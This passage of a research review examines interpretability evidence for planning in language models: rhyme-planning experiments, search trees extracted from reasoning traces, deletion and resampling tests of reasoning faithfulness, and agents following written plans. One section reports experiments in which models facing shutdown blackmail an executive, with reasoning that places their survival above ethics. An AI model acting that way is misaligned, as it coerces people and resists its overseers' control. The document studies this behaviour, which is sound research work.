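In *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, Jacopin (2026) tried to replicate the Haiku result in two small models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, using publicly available cross-layer transcoders. Prolepsis is a proposed pattern in which a model commits to a decision early, attention heads carry it forward, and no later layer corrects it.

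The main experiment used four-line poems that stopped just before the last rhyme, such as one ending "And found a hidden passage". Jacopin suppressed features for words like "about" and injected a feature for "around" at each token in turn. The probability of "around" as the next word rose to 0.457 when the intervention was at the last token, but stayed near 0.00000005 when it was at any other token.

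This effect occurred at the token immediately before the rhyme, whereas the planning site in Haiku was the line break, several words earlier. The original version, from April 2026, presented the effect as a replication of the Haiku finding. A correction in July acknowledged the difference and added that the line break has no causal effect in these models. The spike is compatible with improvisation, since an intervention at the last token can directly raise the next word's score.

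The evidence that the commitment is irrevocable is also weak. Jacopin injected "around" and then tried to override it by injecting "back" in layers 23 to 25, but "around" remained far more likely. Both words were injected, so the result shows little about decisions the model makes without intervention. The study also cites an attention head in layer 21 that did not respond to the correction, but the correction could not have affected it because layer 21 runs before layer 23.

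In a September follow-up, *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) subjected the spike to much harder tests and added two small Qwen-3 models. Randomly chosen features also had their largest effect at the last token, though it was far smaller than that of the rhyme features. The spike's location therefore mostly shows where steering affects the output most directly.

In the follow-up, Jacopin also had the models write a whole line, injecting the new word's feature at the line break. Gemma-2-2B began the new line with "around" in 703 of 720 samples, but rarely ended it with the new rhyme. A typical line, "Around the beach he soon found out", kept the old rhyme. By Jacopin's preregistered measure, 38 of the 720 lines ended in the new rhyme, compared with 21 without the injection. But that measure also counted lines that only repeated "around" at the end, and the increase did not hold under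 the stricter counts Jacopin added afterwards.

Finally, Jacopin patched the line break in Gemma-2-2B without using any features. The two poems in each pair were identical up to the last word of the third line. Replacing the line break's activations in every layer gave the other poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the patch. That difference could easily be chance, and the experiment was large enough to detect a rate of about 1.4%. The activations at the line break did differ between the two poems, so they contained some information about the rhyme word, but the model didn't use it to choose the rhyme.

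### Why the verdicts differ

The table compares these experiments with the feature studies of Haiku, Qwen-3 and Gemma-2-2B.

| Study | Models | Method | Site | Criterion | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Suppressing and injecting features | Line break | Final word and the wording before it change | Sometimes plans the line |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Five Qwen-3 models, 0.6B–14B | Swapping features for the rhyme sound | End of first line | Rhyme changes; new wording suits it | Rhyme sound used, but little sign that it shapes the line |
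| Nainani and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B | Subtracting groups of features | Tokens before the rhyme | Rhyme and earlier words both change | Improvises, in one couplet |
| *What’s the plan?* | 23 models, 1B–32B | Steering with average differences | Rhyme word or line break | New rhyme appears; wording favours it more than chance | All plan |
| Ma and Rui | 14 models, 0.6B–70B | Probes and patching | Rhyme word and line break | Patching the line break changes the rhyme | Only Gemma-3-27B uses the line break |
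| Jacopin, April | Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-1B | Suppressing and injecting features | Every token | Injected word becomes likely at one token | Early commitment claimed; effect only just before the rhyme |
| Jacopin, September | The same two, and Qwen-3 at 0.6B and 1.7B | Features; patching in Gemma only | Every token, especially the line break | A whole new line ends in the new rhyme | No plan found at the line break |

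Much of the disagreement disappears when we compare results at the same token. *What's the plan?* and Ma and Rui both found a strong effect at the line break in Gemma-3-27B and little or none in Qwen-3 and Llama. Both also found that changing the rhyme word changes the rhyme in most models, but they disagree on whether this counts as planning. The results for Gemma-2-9B don't conflict either, because Ma and Rui tested no Gemma-2 models.

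The studies also set different standards for backward planning. *What's the plan?* reports it in Qwen-3 models, while Hanna and Ameisen found little sign of it there. A model passes the regeneration test in *What's the plan?* if its wording favours the rhyme more than chance, so a slight tendency is enough. Hanna and Ameisen's test is harder to pass because the wording must change to suit a new rhyme.

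The results also depend on what counts as a success. In the April study, Jacopin steered Gemma-2-2B with average differences 2,520 times and never made the intended word the model's first choice. *What's the plan?* used a similar kind of steering but counted any word with the right sound as a success. In that paper, steering towards "light" rather than "night", which rhymes with it, moved the probability by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma-2-9B and 50 in Gemma-3-27B. A model may therefore represent a rhyme sound without having selected a specific word.

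Steering also requires a choice of strength. In the September study, the best strength for injecting features ranged from 1 to 25, depending on the model and the transcoder. Jacopin also criticises *What's the plan?* for using a multiplier of 1.5 everywhere, since the average difference was 116.1 units long in Gemma-2-2B and only 4.0 in Llama-3.2-1B. This objection is only partly convincing, because activations can also be much larger in one model than in another, so adding a longer vector does not necessarily have a stronger effect. Jacopin's rerun also fixed the layer at four fifths of the way through each model, whereas *What's the plan?* searched for the best layer. Patching does not require a choice of strength because it inserts values that the model produced itself.

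Size probably explains some of the remaining differences, but it can't explain all of them, because Llama-3.1-70B is more than twice as large as Gemma-3-27B and showed no handoff. Ma and Rui don't know what sets the Gemma model apart.

### A readable node off the causal path

Someone who had only the probe results might draw the same diagram for both of these models, with the rhyme passing through the line break. The patches support a different diagram for each:

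```
Gemma-3-27B:   "fright"  →  line break  →  "night"

Qwen-3-32B:    "fright"  →  "night"
                  │
                  └─→  line break  (readable, no effect found)
```

In Qwen-3-32B, the line break is a sensible place for a plan, and a probe can decode the coming rhyme there before the model writes the line, but patching the activations at that position changes almost nothing. This is a documented case in a large language model of information that is decodable but, as far as the patches show, not causally used. A plan graph with a node for the rhyme at the line break would have the right content at the right time, but would be wrong to draw an arrow from that node to the later output.

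It is also easy to read too much into the Gemma diagram. The five heads copy something from "fright" to the line break, but that might be only the word's sound. In that case, the heads would only have moved the rhyme cue, and the model could still choose "night" at the last moment. Haiku had features for particular words, such as "rabbit" and "habit", at the line break, which is better evidence of a plan. The experiment with "light" and "night" suggests that Gemma-3-27B may also represent particular words there, but it used only one test line.

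A model can even write a line that leads up to its rhyme without storing a plan. At each word, it could look back at "fright" and favour wording that makes a rhyme easier, just as the reflex agent in the maze rereads the map at every step. The regeneration test would detect the effect on the wording, but a diagram with a node for the chosen rhyme would be wrong.

### Plans held in more than one place

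The failure of a patch at the line break doesn't prove that the line break is irrelevant, because later words can still read the unpatched rhyme word directly. *What's the plan?* shows that this is a real possibility in Gemma-3-27B. The researchers blocked attention to the rhyme word, to the line break, or to both. The model still rhymed and planned well when either one was available, though its regeneration scores were highest when both were. It could no longer rhyme well when both were blocked. Each token can apparently substitute for the other, much like the backup components that hide real causes from ablation.

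The five heads in Gemma-3-27B also looked unimportant when Ma and Rui patched them one at a time.

In Qwen-3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, though, the patches at the rhyme word are evidence against an equally important copy at the line break. They worked throughout the layers Ma and Rui tested, including later ones, where the line break already contained readable information about the old rhyme. If later words had relied on both tokens equally, that information should have weakened the effect of the patch. These models probably read mostly the rhyme word, and any copy at the line break is at most a backup.

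A plan spread over several words of the second line would be harder to find. Ma and Rui got no new rhymes when they patched those words, but they patched only one position at a time. Jacopin patched every layer, which would detect a plan spread over layers but not one spread over tokens.

A useful experiment would repeat the attention test on Qwen-3-32B, blocking attention to the rhyme word from the second line but not from the line break. If the model still rhymed, the line break would hold a usable copy of the rhyme information after all, and the diagram would need a second arrow, labeled as a path the model may use only when the usual one is blocked.

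## Search trees extracted from written reasoning, and what deleting branches shows

A model that plans a rhyme writes nothing about the plan, so researchers have to look for it in activations. In a reasoning trace, the model writes out the options it is considering, and a second model can turn that text into a tree. The tree may misrepresent the text, and the text itself may not reflect how the model decides. People can check for the first problem by reading the tree alongside the text. To check for the second, researchers have to compare the tree with the model's choices, or edit the text and see what the model does next.

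### Is the tree true to the text?

Chen and colleagues ran a four-in-a-row tournament in which 27 language models played one another four times each. Commercial models such as GPT-5 return only summaries of their reasoning, so the analysis covers the 14 models with complete traces. These models produced 9,696 traces over 1,092 games.

A program that only collected coordinates from the text could not have produced the trees, because models also write coordinates when they describe the board, as in "White has a piece at (1,3)". The researchers tried such a program, and it picked up 18.1 coordinates per trace, while a human annotator marked only 6.3 as moves under consideration.

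GPT-5, the extractor, did much better. Its tree matched the annotator's exactly in 75.0% of 140 traces, ten from each model. When the trees differed, they typically differed by a single node. Accuracy fell with depth. GPT-5 found 97.3% of the annotator's nodes at depth 1, the model's own possible next moves, but 83.7% at depth 4. It added about as many wrong nodes as it missed correct ones. Any rule that relies on deep nodes is therefore at a small disadvantage.

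Most trees were shallow, with average maximum depths ranging from 1.00 to 3.48 moves across models, counting each player's turn as one move. Models that considered more first moves won more often. Once the researchers controlled for the number of first moves considered, depth did not predict the win rate (p = 0.82), though 14 models are too few to rule out a modest effect.

### Four rules for using the tree

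Chen and colleagues asked which of four rules for using a tree best predicts the model's move. All four use a formula, $h(s)$, that scores a position $s$ for the model by counting the model's patterns, such as unblocked pairs and threes, and subtracting the opponent's.

The no-tree rule ignores the trace and scores the position after every legal move. The myopic rule does the same, but only for the first moves that appear in the tree, and ignores everything below them. The full-tree rule scores only the ends of the branches, then passes the values up on the assumption that each player will choose what is best for that player:

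$$V(s) = \begin{cases} h(s) & \text{if the tree stops at } s \\ \max_{s'} V(s') & \text{if the model moves next} \\ \min_{s'} V(s') & \text{if the opponent moves next} \end{cases}$$

Here $s'$ stands for the positions directly below $s$ in the tree. The discount rule mixes a position's own score with the value from below:

$$V(s) = (1-\gamma)\,h(s) + \gamma \times (\max \text{ or } \min \text{ of } V(s'))$$

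With $\gamma = 0$ this is the myopic rule, and with $\gamma = 1$ it is the full-tree rule. Under every rule, the probability of a move is proportional to $e^{V}$, where $V$ is the move's value.

In this small tree, with invented scores, the rules disagree:

```
current board
├─ move A          score  5
│  ├─ reply A1     score −4
│  └─ reply A2     score  2
└─ move B          score  3
   ├─ reply B1     score  1
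   └─ reply B2     score  2
```

The myopic rule favours A, because 5 is more than 3. The full-tree rule assumes that the opponent would answer A with A1 and B with B1, which makes A worth −4 and B worth 1, so it favours B. The discount rule switches from A to B once $\gamma$ is above about 0.29. The no-tree rule might favour a move that isn't in the trace.

### The moves fit the myopic rule best

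Chen and colleagues fitted the rules to 13 of the 14 models, because the other had too few usable trees. The myopic rule predicted moves better than the full-tree rule for every model. On turns where the two rules disagreed, the myopic rule was right 1,236 times and the full-tree rule 512 times. The best value of $\gamma$ was close to zero for every model. The no-tree rule did worse than the others, so knowing which first moves a model wrote about helps predict its choice. In earlier research on the same game, tree search predicted human players' moves better than a myopic rule did.

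To check that their method could tell the rules apart, the researchers also generated artificial moves from the myopic and full-tree rules. They recovered the right rule in both cases for 12 of the 13 models. They then repeated the analysis with a more general scoring formula, in case the original one suited shallow positions. The myopic rule still fitted better than the full-tree rule for every model, but $\gamma$ was 0.21, 0.23 and 0.44 for three of them. The researchers describe these values as little weight on deeper nodes. That is too strong for GPT-OSS-120B at medium reasoning effort, because its $\gamma$ of 0.44 would change the choice in the small tree from A to B.

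A model that fits the myopic rule may still take the next turn into account. For example, if the opponent has three in a row and moves next, the position is lost, and $h$ can reflect this without any node for the opponent's reply.

The full-tree rule may also be at an unfair disadvantage. Suppose the trace above had mentioned only one reply to A, which lowered A's value from 5 to 1, and no reply to B, which therefore kept its score of 3. The full-tree rule would then favour B only because the model stopped writing about it sooner. If models write most about the moves they go on to choose, the rule will tend to lower those moves' scores. The scoring formula has a setting for threats by the player who moves next, which may partly correct this. The test with artificial moves can't detect the problem, because it generates those moves from the same uneven trees.

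### Deleting a branch

Chen and colleagues edited the traces of three models to test whether the text affected the move, which a good fit does not show. Claude Opus 4.7 labelled each paragraph with its role, the first move it belonged to, and the depth of every move it considered. Its labels closely matched a human annotator's on a sample of 150 paragraphs. The researchers then deleted some of the paragraphs and had each model choose a move based on the rest. They always deleted the paragraphs that announced the final decision, so that the model could not just repeat it.

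The table shows how often the move changed, with the three models in the same order throughout:

| Text deleted | Branch for the chosen move | Largest other branch |
|---|---|---|
| Whole branch | 32.0%, 38.8%, 60.2% | 1.2%, 0.0%, 0.4% |
| Branch, with depth-1 paragraphs restored | 4.1%, 2.5%, 4.5% | 2.1%, 0.0%, 1.7% |
| Branch, with depth-1 and depth-2 paragraphs restored | 3.7%, 2.1%, 2.4% | 1.7%, 0.0%, 1.7% |

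Deleting only the final decision changed the move in 0.0% to 2.1% of turns.

This is good evidence that the written branch affects the move, at least on some turns. Deleting another large branch had almost no effect, so losing text doesn't by itself explain the changes. Chen and colleagues go further and conclude that the shallow paragraphs drive the choice, while deeper ones have a negligible effect.

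### Could a shallow paragraph carry a deep verdict?

That conclusion depends on what counts as a shallow paragraph. According to the labelling instructions in the paper's appendix, depth comes from the moves a paragraph considers, whatever reasoning led to it. These invented paragraphs show what the restoring rules would do:

| Paragraph | Depths | When it returns |
|---|---|---|
| "Let me try (2,4)." | 1 | First step |
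| "If I play (2,4), they block at (1,3) and I win at (2,6)." | 1, 2, 3 | Never |
| "They could also answer at (2,2)." | 2 | Second step |
| "So (2,4) looks winning." | 1 | First step |

The last paragraph reports the result of the second. If the model wrote "looks winning" only because it had searched three moves ahead, restoring that sentence would still be enough to make it choose (2,4) again. The experiment would then show no effect of deep search on a turn that deep search had decided. The researchers knew that traces contain such paragraphs, because their labelling scheme has a category for verdicts that close a branch, but they don't report results without them. Comparisons between first moves can be restored in the same way.

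The second step restores only paragraphs that consider the opponent's replies and no other moves. A paragraph that follows a line of play usually names the model's own move as well, so this step leaves it out. The small differences between the last two rows of the table are therefore weak evidence about complete lines of play.

The deletion test shows that the model doesn't need most of the deep text in its context when it answers. The moves' fit with the myopic rule is better evidence about whether that text shaped the verdict. If the verdicts accurately summed up a deep search, the moves should have followed the full-tree rule more often than they did. A more direct test would delete the deep paragraphs and everything after them, then let the model write a new verdict.

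### When deletion changes nothing

After the whole branch was deleted, the models still played the same move in 39.8% to 68.0% of turns. One possible explanation is that their activations already made that move more likely before they wrote anything, as Cox and colleagues found on other tasks. In those cases, the branch would be a post-hoc rationalization.

But the remaining text could also lead the model back to the same move. The researchers left in the opening paragraphs, where models scan the board for threats. If a model playing White has written there that Black has three in a row with a gap at (1,3), it can probably choose that square without the deleted branch. The same square may also appear in another branch as the opponent's best reply. Or the model may have rejected every move that remains in the text, and choose the missing one by elimination.

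Running the models on the same positions with no trace would help separate these explanations. If a model usually makes the same move without writing anything, the text was probably unnecessary on those turns. If it doesn't, something in the remaining paragraphs must have helped.

The turns on which the move did change are also ambiguous. After the edit, the researchers closed the reasoning and gave the model at most 64 tokens to answer, so it couldn't reconsider the missing move. It may have picked one of the moves the text still discussed. If so, the trace affected the decision mainly by listing candidate moves, and the search beneath them had little effect.

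### A winning move with the wrong reason

Sometimes a trace contains the right move and a false account of why it is right. Nagar and Tan (2026), in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, describe three small language models that they trained by reinforcement learning to play tic-tac-toe. The best of them, with 1.5 billion parameters, found an optimal move in up to 75.6% of positions, compared with 8.0% before training. In one position it was X's turn:

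```
.  O  X
X  .  X
O  .  O
```

The model chose the centre, which wins immediately by completing the middle row. But it wrote in its trace that the move wins along the diagonal from the top left to the bottom right, where the bottom-right corner holds an O. A diagram extracted from this trace would show the correct move with an incorrect reason for it.

Even so, deleting the trace might well have changed the move, because the trace mentioned the centre square before the model answered. Nagar and Tan don't report such a test.

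Two other examples are less informative. In one, the trace describes a forced win for O that requires X to play on a square X already occupies. The move counts as optimal, but O has only two legal moves and loses after either. In the other, the trace miscounts the pieces and the empty squares, but four of the six legal moves are equally good. These examples were also selected, so they show that such mismatches occur but not how often.

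Nagar and Tan also used probes to study what training had changed. At a middle layer, a probe's score for whether the player had a certain win or needed to block was 0.686 before training and 0.684 afterwards, where 0.5 is chance. They conclude that the model learned to better use information already explicit in the prompt, such as how far the game had progressed, rather than learning new strategic concepts. But they took these readings at the last token of the prompt, so, as they acknowledge, the probes would miss anything the model worked out while writing its trace.

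Their patching results don't settle the matter either. Replacing the activations at the answer position with those from a similar board made the model choose that board's best move in 66 of 100 pairs, up from 10. This worked at layer 25 of 28 but not at the three earlier layers they tested. The late layer, like the next-action channels in the Sokoban network, holds the answer shortly before the model gives it, so patching there doesn't show how the model reached that answer.

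### Resampling a step

The deletion test with four-in-a-row forces the model to answer as soon as the edit is made. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, let the model carry on reasoning instead. They cut a trace just before a sentence, have the model write the rest again 100 times, and compare the final answers with those from 100 continuations that keep the sentence. A new sentence may say much the same thing in other words, so they count only the runs in which it has a different meaning, as measured by a separate language model. The importance of sentence $S_i$ is:

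$$\text{importance}(S_i) = D_{\text{KL}}\big[\,p(\text{answer} \mid S_i \text{ replaced}) \;\|\; p(\text{answer} \mid S_i \text{ kept})\,\big]$$

$D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how much two distributions differ, and is zero when they are the same. It is the sum, over all answers, of the answer's probability in the first distribution times the logarithm of that probability divided by its probability in the second. If the model answers "19" in 80% of runs with the sentence and 30% without it, and otherwise answers "20", the importance is $0.3\ln(0.3/0.8) + 0.7\ln(0.7/0.2)$, or about 0.58.

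The researchers applied this to ten hard maths problems, using one correct and one incorrect trace for each. In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has. It began by multiplying five digits by four bits each, which gives 20. The correct answer is 19, because the first 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three bits. In sentence 13, the model decided to convert the number to decimal first, and the share of continuations that reached 19 rose sharply.

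When the researchers forced an answer straight after sentence 13, they missed this effect because the model had not yet done the conversion. Across the traces, calculations seemed to matter most with forced answers, but plans and changes of mind mattered more with resampling because they determined which calculations the model went on to do. Chen and colleagues' test has the same limitation as the forced answers. A deep line of play might matter because of what the model would write next, and their models had no chance to write it.

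Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge that resampling can make a sentence seem unimportant even though the trace relied on it, if the model would have reached the same conclusion by another route. Their main results also come from only 20 traces of one 14-billion-parameter model, on problems it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. On easier problems, fewer sentences would be likely to change the answer.

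### Graphs of which step depends on which

The same resampled runs can be used to link sentences in a graph of the reasoning. If a later sentence, or one like it, appears in 70% of runs that keep an earlier sentence and 20% of runs that replace it, the link between the two sentences has a strength of 0.5. This strength includes indirect effects, where the earlier sentence leads to the later one through others.

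To estimate direct effects, Bogdan and colleagues prevented the model from attending to one sentence and measured how much its predictions changed in each later sentence. In the trace about 66666, this linked the early decision to recheck the answer of 20 to the point where the trace identifies the conflict with 19, and to the later explanation of the mistake. These links agreed only loosely with those found by resampling, with an average rank correlation of 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. The researchers consider this substantial, because the methods measure partly different things and resampling is noisy. Still, the two methods would produce graphs with quite different arrows. Blocking attention also puts the model in a condition that doesn't occur in normal use.

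Other graphs come from the text alone. The same study used a labelling prompt to have GPT-4o list the earlier sentences that each sentence uses. Such a list can correctly describe the written argument without showing that the reasoning model needed the earlier sentences to write the later ones.

Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, propose a graph whose nodes are pieces of text, rather than features as in the graphs described earlier. An existing attribution method estimates how much each earlier piece of text contributed to each later one. The researchers set negative estimates to zero and scale the rest so that the arrows into each generated piece add up to 1. They then multiply the values along each path. If a sentence contributes 0.4 to the answer, and a fact in the prompt contributes 0.5 to that sentence, the fact contributes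 0.2 to the answer by this path.

Walker and Ewetz call the graph an abstraction for tracing influence and don't present it as a direct reading of the model's computation. Removing the negative estimates makes the totals stable, but it would be a serious omission in a search tree, because a paragraph that argues against the move the model eventually makes should have a negative effect on that move, and the graph would have no arrow for it.

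### When the model repairs the edit

An investigator can also replace a reasoning step with its opposite, rather than delete or resample it. In *Project Ariadne*, Khanzadeh (2026) reversed the logic of the first reasoning step of an agent based on GPT-4o and let it continue. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then rated the similarity $S$ of the old and new answers from 0 to 1, and the faithfulness score was $1 - S$. A case counted as a violation if the answer stayed nearly the same despite a strong contradiction. The violation rate was 92% for general knowledge, 96% for science and 20% for maths. Khanzadeh concludes that much of the reasoning on factual questions is "theater".

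These rates are hard to rely on. The paper refers to 500 queries but reports the results of 30 audits. Even with rounding, a rate of 92% requires at least 12 cases and a rate of 96% at least 23, so 30 traces can't produce both unless some are counted more than once. The test also changed only the first step, and its results depend on another model's judgement of similarity.

The bigger problem is that an answer can stay the same even when it depends on the written reasoning. Khanzadeh notes that the agent often spots the contradiction in later steps and returns to its original view. In one case, the altered step denied that humans cause climate change, and the final answer was almost the same as before. If the agent reached that answer by writing that the step was mistaken, the answer may well depend on the text, including the correction. An answer should count as a violation only if it contradicts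 reasoning that the model left uncorrected. The violation rates also include cases where the model corrected the altered step, so they overstate by an unknown amount how often the text was irrelevant.

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, tested whether the source of the new text matters. In scenarios where a model tends to blackmail someone or expose wrongdoing, they inserted sentences that might discourage this, such as expressions of doubt. Some were handwritten, some came from other models, and some came from the same model's reasoning in other runs. The inserted sentences had little effect on how often the model took the action. Sentences that the model produced itself at that point in the trace had much larger effects, and for some targets they eliminated the behaviour.

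The immediate effects differed less. In the blackmail scenario, handwritten sentences shifted the model's plan in the surrounding text 64.7% of the time, and sentences the model had generated did so 67.4% of the time. But the model ignored 24.5% of the handwritten sentences and only 11.4% of its own. A handwritten step that fails to change an answer is therefore weak evidence that the model ignores its reasoning. The same caution applies to experiments that swap agents' reasoning.

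Macar and colleagues also handle ideas that return after an edit. They resample a sentence, and if the same idea appears later in the trace, they resample there too, until it no longer appears. The idea's resilience is the number of rounds this takes. They then measure how the outcome changes when the idea is absent from the entire trace.

They applied this to four models in a scenario where an AI agent learns that it is about to be shut down and that the executive responsible is having an affair. For each model, they started with 20 traces that ended in blackmail. Some sentences in these traces put the model's survival above ethics. The ideas in those sentences disappeared after about one to four rounds, and removing them barely changed the outcome ($D_{\text{KL}}$ of roughly 0.001 to 0.003). Sentences that planned the blackmail had a larger effect. This is partly inevitable, since a trace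 that contains no blackmail plan is unlikely to end in blackmail.

A goal tree extracted from one of the original traces would probably put "survive" at the top and "blackmail the executive" below it. The resampling results are evidence against a causal link from the first statement to the second. They are weaker evidence about the model's motives, because the emails about the shutdown remain in the prompt after the sentences about survival are removed. Experiments with hidden hints show that a model can respond to something in its prompt without mentioning it. Macar and colleagues describe their result as a null finding and don't claim that it settles whether self-preservation plays a part.

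## Agents acting over many steps: does the written plan still guide the action?

A reasoning trace in four-in-a-row leads to a single move. An agent that does chores in a simulated house has to take many actions, and it often writes a plan before most of them. For an invented task, the plan might be:

```
put a hot apple on the table
├─ find the apple
├─ heat it in the microwave
└─ carry it to the table
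```

The written plan is a natural goal tree for the agent, since the agent wrote it, it lists the subgoals in order, and an observer can assign nearly every later action to one of its branches. But finishing the task doesn't show that the agent followed the plan, just as reaching the treasure didn't show that the maze agent had a stored subgoal. An agent holding a cold apple in front of a microwave can work out what to do from the task and the latest observation, without consulting the plan. Failing the task doesn't show that the agent ignored the plan either, since it may have followed a bad one.

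### Replaying a run without its plan

*Plans Fade Fast* (Mehta and Datta, 2026) measured how much an earlier plan still affects an agent's activations. The agents worked in ALFWorld, a text-based household environment, and wrote a short thought and an action at each step. Near the start of each run, the researchers asked the agent for a step-by-step plan. The request and answer (the "plan exchange") stayed in the history given to the model before every action.

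The researchers made a second version of each history, with the same thoughts, actions and observations but no plan exchange. They call this method replay pairing. At each step, they ran the model on both versions and compared the activations at the last token before its response:

$$\text{contrast} = 1 - \cos(h_{\text{with}},\ h_{\text{without}})$$

Here $h_{\text{with}}$ and $h_{\text{without}}$ are the activations at one layer with and without the exchange. The contrast is 0 if they point in the same direction and 1 if they are perpendicular.

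Before the plan, the two histories were identical and the contrast was practically zero. In Llama-3.1-70B, across 80 tasks and 15 layers, the contrast averaged 0.453 at the first action after the plan and fell to 0.110 at the second. In the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, tested on 20 tasks, it fell from 0.382 to 0.068 between the same two actions.

Mehta and Datta point out several confounds that weaken the case that the agent uses its plan once and then ignores it. Including the exchange makes the history longer, shifts the positions of later words, and changes the structure of the conversation. A question about something irrelevant might therefore also produce a large contrast at first. To isolate the effect of the plan's content, researchers would need controls such as filler of the same length or a plan with its steps shuffled.

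The fall in contrast is also ambiguous, because the history without the exchange still contains thoughts that the agent wrote when the plan was in its context. Suppose its first thought was "I'll find the apple, then heat it, then take it to the table." At the next step, both histories contain the plan, so the contrast could be small even if the agent is following the plan closely.

A difference in activations also may not change what the agent does. Mehta and Datta discarded the model's responses to the histories without the plan. They could have tested more directly whether the exchange affected the agent's actions by counting how often those responses contained a different action.

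Of 31 runs that another model judged to have departed from the plan, 74.2% had a contrast that fell below 0.05 before the first departure. This is weak evidence that fading caused the departures, because the contrast generally fell early and the drop would come before most later events anyway. In a separate experiment on 30 tasks, repeatedly putting the plan back into the history made almost no difference to the number of tasks solved. The agent may have stopped using the plan, or it may not have needed another copy.

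The contrast doesn't always fall early. In Qwen3-32B, which writes a reasoning trace before each action, it grew to about 0.13 by the last steps measured. That experiment used only 15 tasks and had longer runs, so it isn't a controlled comparison with Llama.

Reasoning traces also make replay pairing harder, because they often restate the plan. With a Llama-based reasoning model, the researchers tried removing earlier traces only from the history without the plan. This produced a contrast of 0.0199 at one layer before the agent had written any plan, so the edit itself was affecting the activations. Removing the traces from both histories avoids this problem, but the researchers have only five such pairs and no longer have the program that collected them.

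### Keeping the plan and deleting the rest

An agent's history can become too long for the model to read, so developers often delete or summarise older messages. In a separate test, Mehta and Datta compared four ways of managing the history, with five runs on each of 30 household tasks:

| What Llama-3.1-70B could read | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Full history | 85 of 150 (56.7%) |
| Instructions and four recent messages | 33 of 150 (22.0%) |
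| The same, plus the plan exchange | 31 of 150 (20.7%) |
| The same, plus reminders triggered by a probe | 37 of 150 (24.7%) |

Keeping the plan did not make up for losing the other messages. The agent had also lost its record of earlier actions and observations, so this result doesn't show that the plan was useless. A plan such as "find the apple, then heat it" is of limited help to an agent without a list of the cupboards it has already searched.

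The test lacks a condition that removes only the plan exchange. If success stayed near 56.7% in that condition, the agent could do without the exchange, whereas a drop would mean the exchange was necessary but not sufficient. The results for individual tasks are also missing, so the researchers couldn't calculate margins of error that allow for repeated runs on the same task. The three shortened histories differ by only a few successes, which could easily be chance.

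### Writing new reasoning or keeping the old

Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, separated the effect of reasoning before an action from the effect of being able to reread earlier reasoning. Their agent had to move unlocked log files into an archive without touching locked ones. The first message listed the state of every lock. During the task, background events reversed individual locks, but the announcements didn't give the new state:

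```
start              beta.log is unlocked
after command 2    beta.log's lock has been toggled    [now locked]
after command 4    beta.log's lock has been toggled    [now unlocked]
```

The agent didn't see the notes in brackets, so it had to work them out. It could always read its full history of commands and observations. The researchers varied only whether it reasoned before each command and whether its earlier reasoning stayed in the history. They then measured the share of its attempts to move or delete a file that targeted a locked one:

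| Condition | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 22.8% | 15.2% |
| New reasoning at each step, old reasoning deleted | 1.9% | 4.8% |
| New reasoning at each step, old reasoning kept | 1.4% | 3.4% |

For Qwen3-8B, writing new reasoning reduced violations by 20.9 percentage points. Keeping the old reasoning as well reduced them by another 0.5 points, which could be chance. The pattern was similar for Qwen3.5-9B but less certain.

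Keeping old reasoning was more useful in other conditions. When Mouseli and Moayedi doubled the task's length to 16 turns, it reduced Qwen3-8B's violations by 2.8 points (95% interval 0.6 to 5.1). When the agent had to choose a command without new reasoning, it reduced Qwen3-8B's violations from 5.25 to 1.25 per 100 on 400 saved decisions, although the agent also attempted fewer moves.

But old notes can become wrong. The researchers chose 75 histories per model in which the agent had correctly noted that a file was unlocked, and compared its next command with and without a new event that locked the file. The table shows how often it moved the file when it could read its notes:

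| Model and condition | File still unlocked | File now locked |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no new reasoning | 36 of 75 | 31 of 75 |
| Qwen3-8B, new reasoning | 52 of 75 | 21 of 75 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, no new reasoning | 33 of 75 | 17 of 75 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, new reasoning | 40 of 75 | 1 of 75 |

Without new reasoning, Qwen3-8B barely responded to the event. Removing its notes as well reduced the number of times it moved the locked file from 31 to 10, so the outdated notes were influencing its actions. New reasoning made both models respond much more strongly, but Qwen3-8B still made 21 mistakes, all in cases where the same file's lock had changed earlier in the task. In a repeat of the experiment, numbering the events so that the agent could tell them apart reduced these mistakes from 26 to 13.

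### Which parts of the reasoning matter

New reasoning might help only because it gives the model more tokens in which to compute. To test this, Mouseli and Moayedi took 400 saved histories per model and supplied different text before the next command. These are the shares of attempted moves and deletions that targeted locked files:

| Text supplied | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 40.4% |
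| Dots, one for each token of the model's own reasoning | 46.6% | 39.6% |
| Reasoning from another episode | 82.1% | 40.0% |
| A correct table of every file's location and lock | 31.7% | 15.6% |
| The model's own reasoning | 5.8% | 4.3% |

Each percentage comes from only 25 to 128 attempts, but the model's own reasoning clearly helped far more than dots did. More surprisingly, it also helped more than the correct table did. With the table, Qwen3-8B checked locks less often and moved more files, including some that the table listed as locked. Giving the agent the state of the locks was therefore not enough for it to choose a safe command.

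Next, the researchers made pairs of histories that differed only in whether one log file was locked at the start. They gave the agent the locked version of the history, along with the reasoning it had written for the unlocked version. Qwen3-8B moved the locked file in 43 of 114 pairs, and Qwen3.5-9B moved it in 41 of 104. Neither model moved it when given the reasoning it had written for the locked version. When the researchers kept the reasoning the same and changed the history, the decision to move the file changed in at most two pairs per model.

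The action therefore followed the current reasoning even when the true history contradicted it. For Qwen3-8B, this was also true when the lock had changed during the task. Qwen3.5-9B rarely moved the file in that version of the test, whichever reasoning it had, so swapping the reasoning made little difference.

By contrast, when the researchers made a narrower edit, changing only explicit statements about the file's lock in the model's own reasoning (for example, from "locked" to "unlocked"), the decision about moving the file changed in only one of 337 edited traces across the two models. In one trace, the edited text listed `alpha.log` as unlocked, but the original instruction not to touch it was still there, and the agent left the file alone.

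Someone who ran only this edit might conclude that the reasoning had no effect on the action, which the swaps show would be wrong. A diagram of the reasoning could look like this:

```
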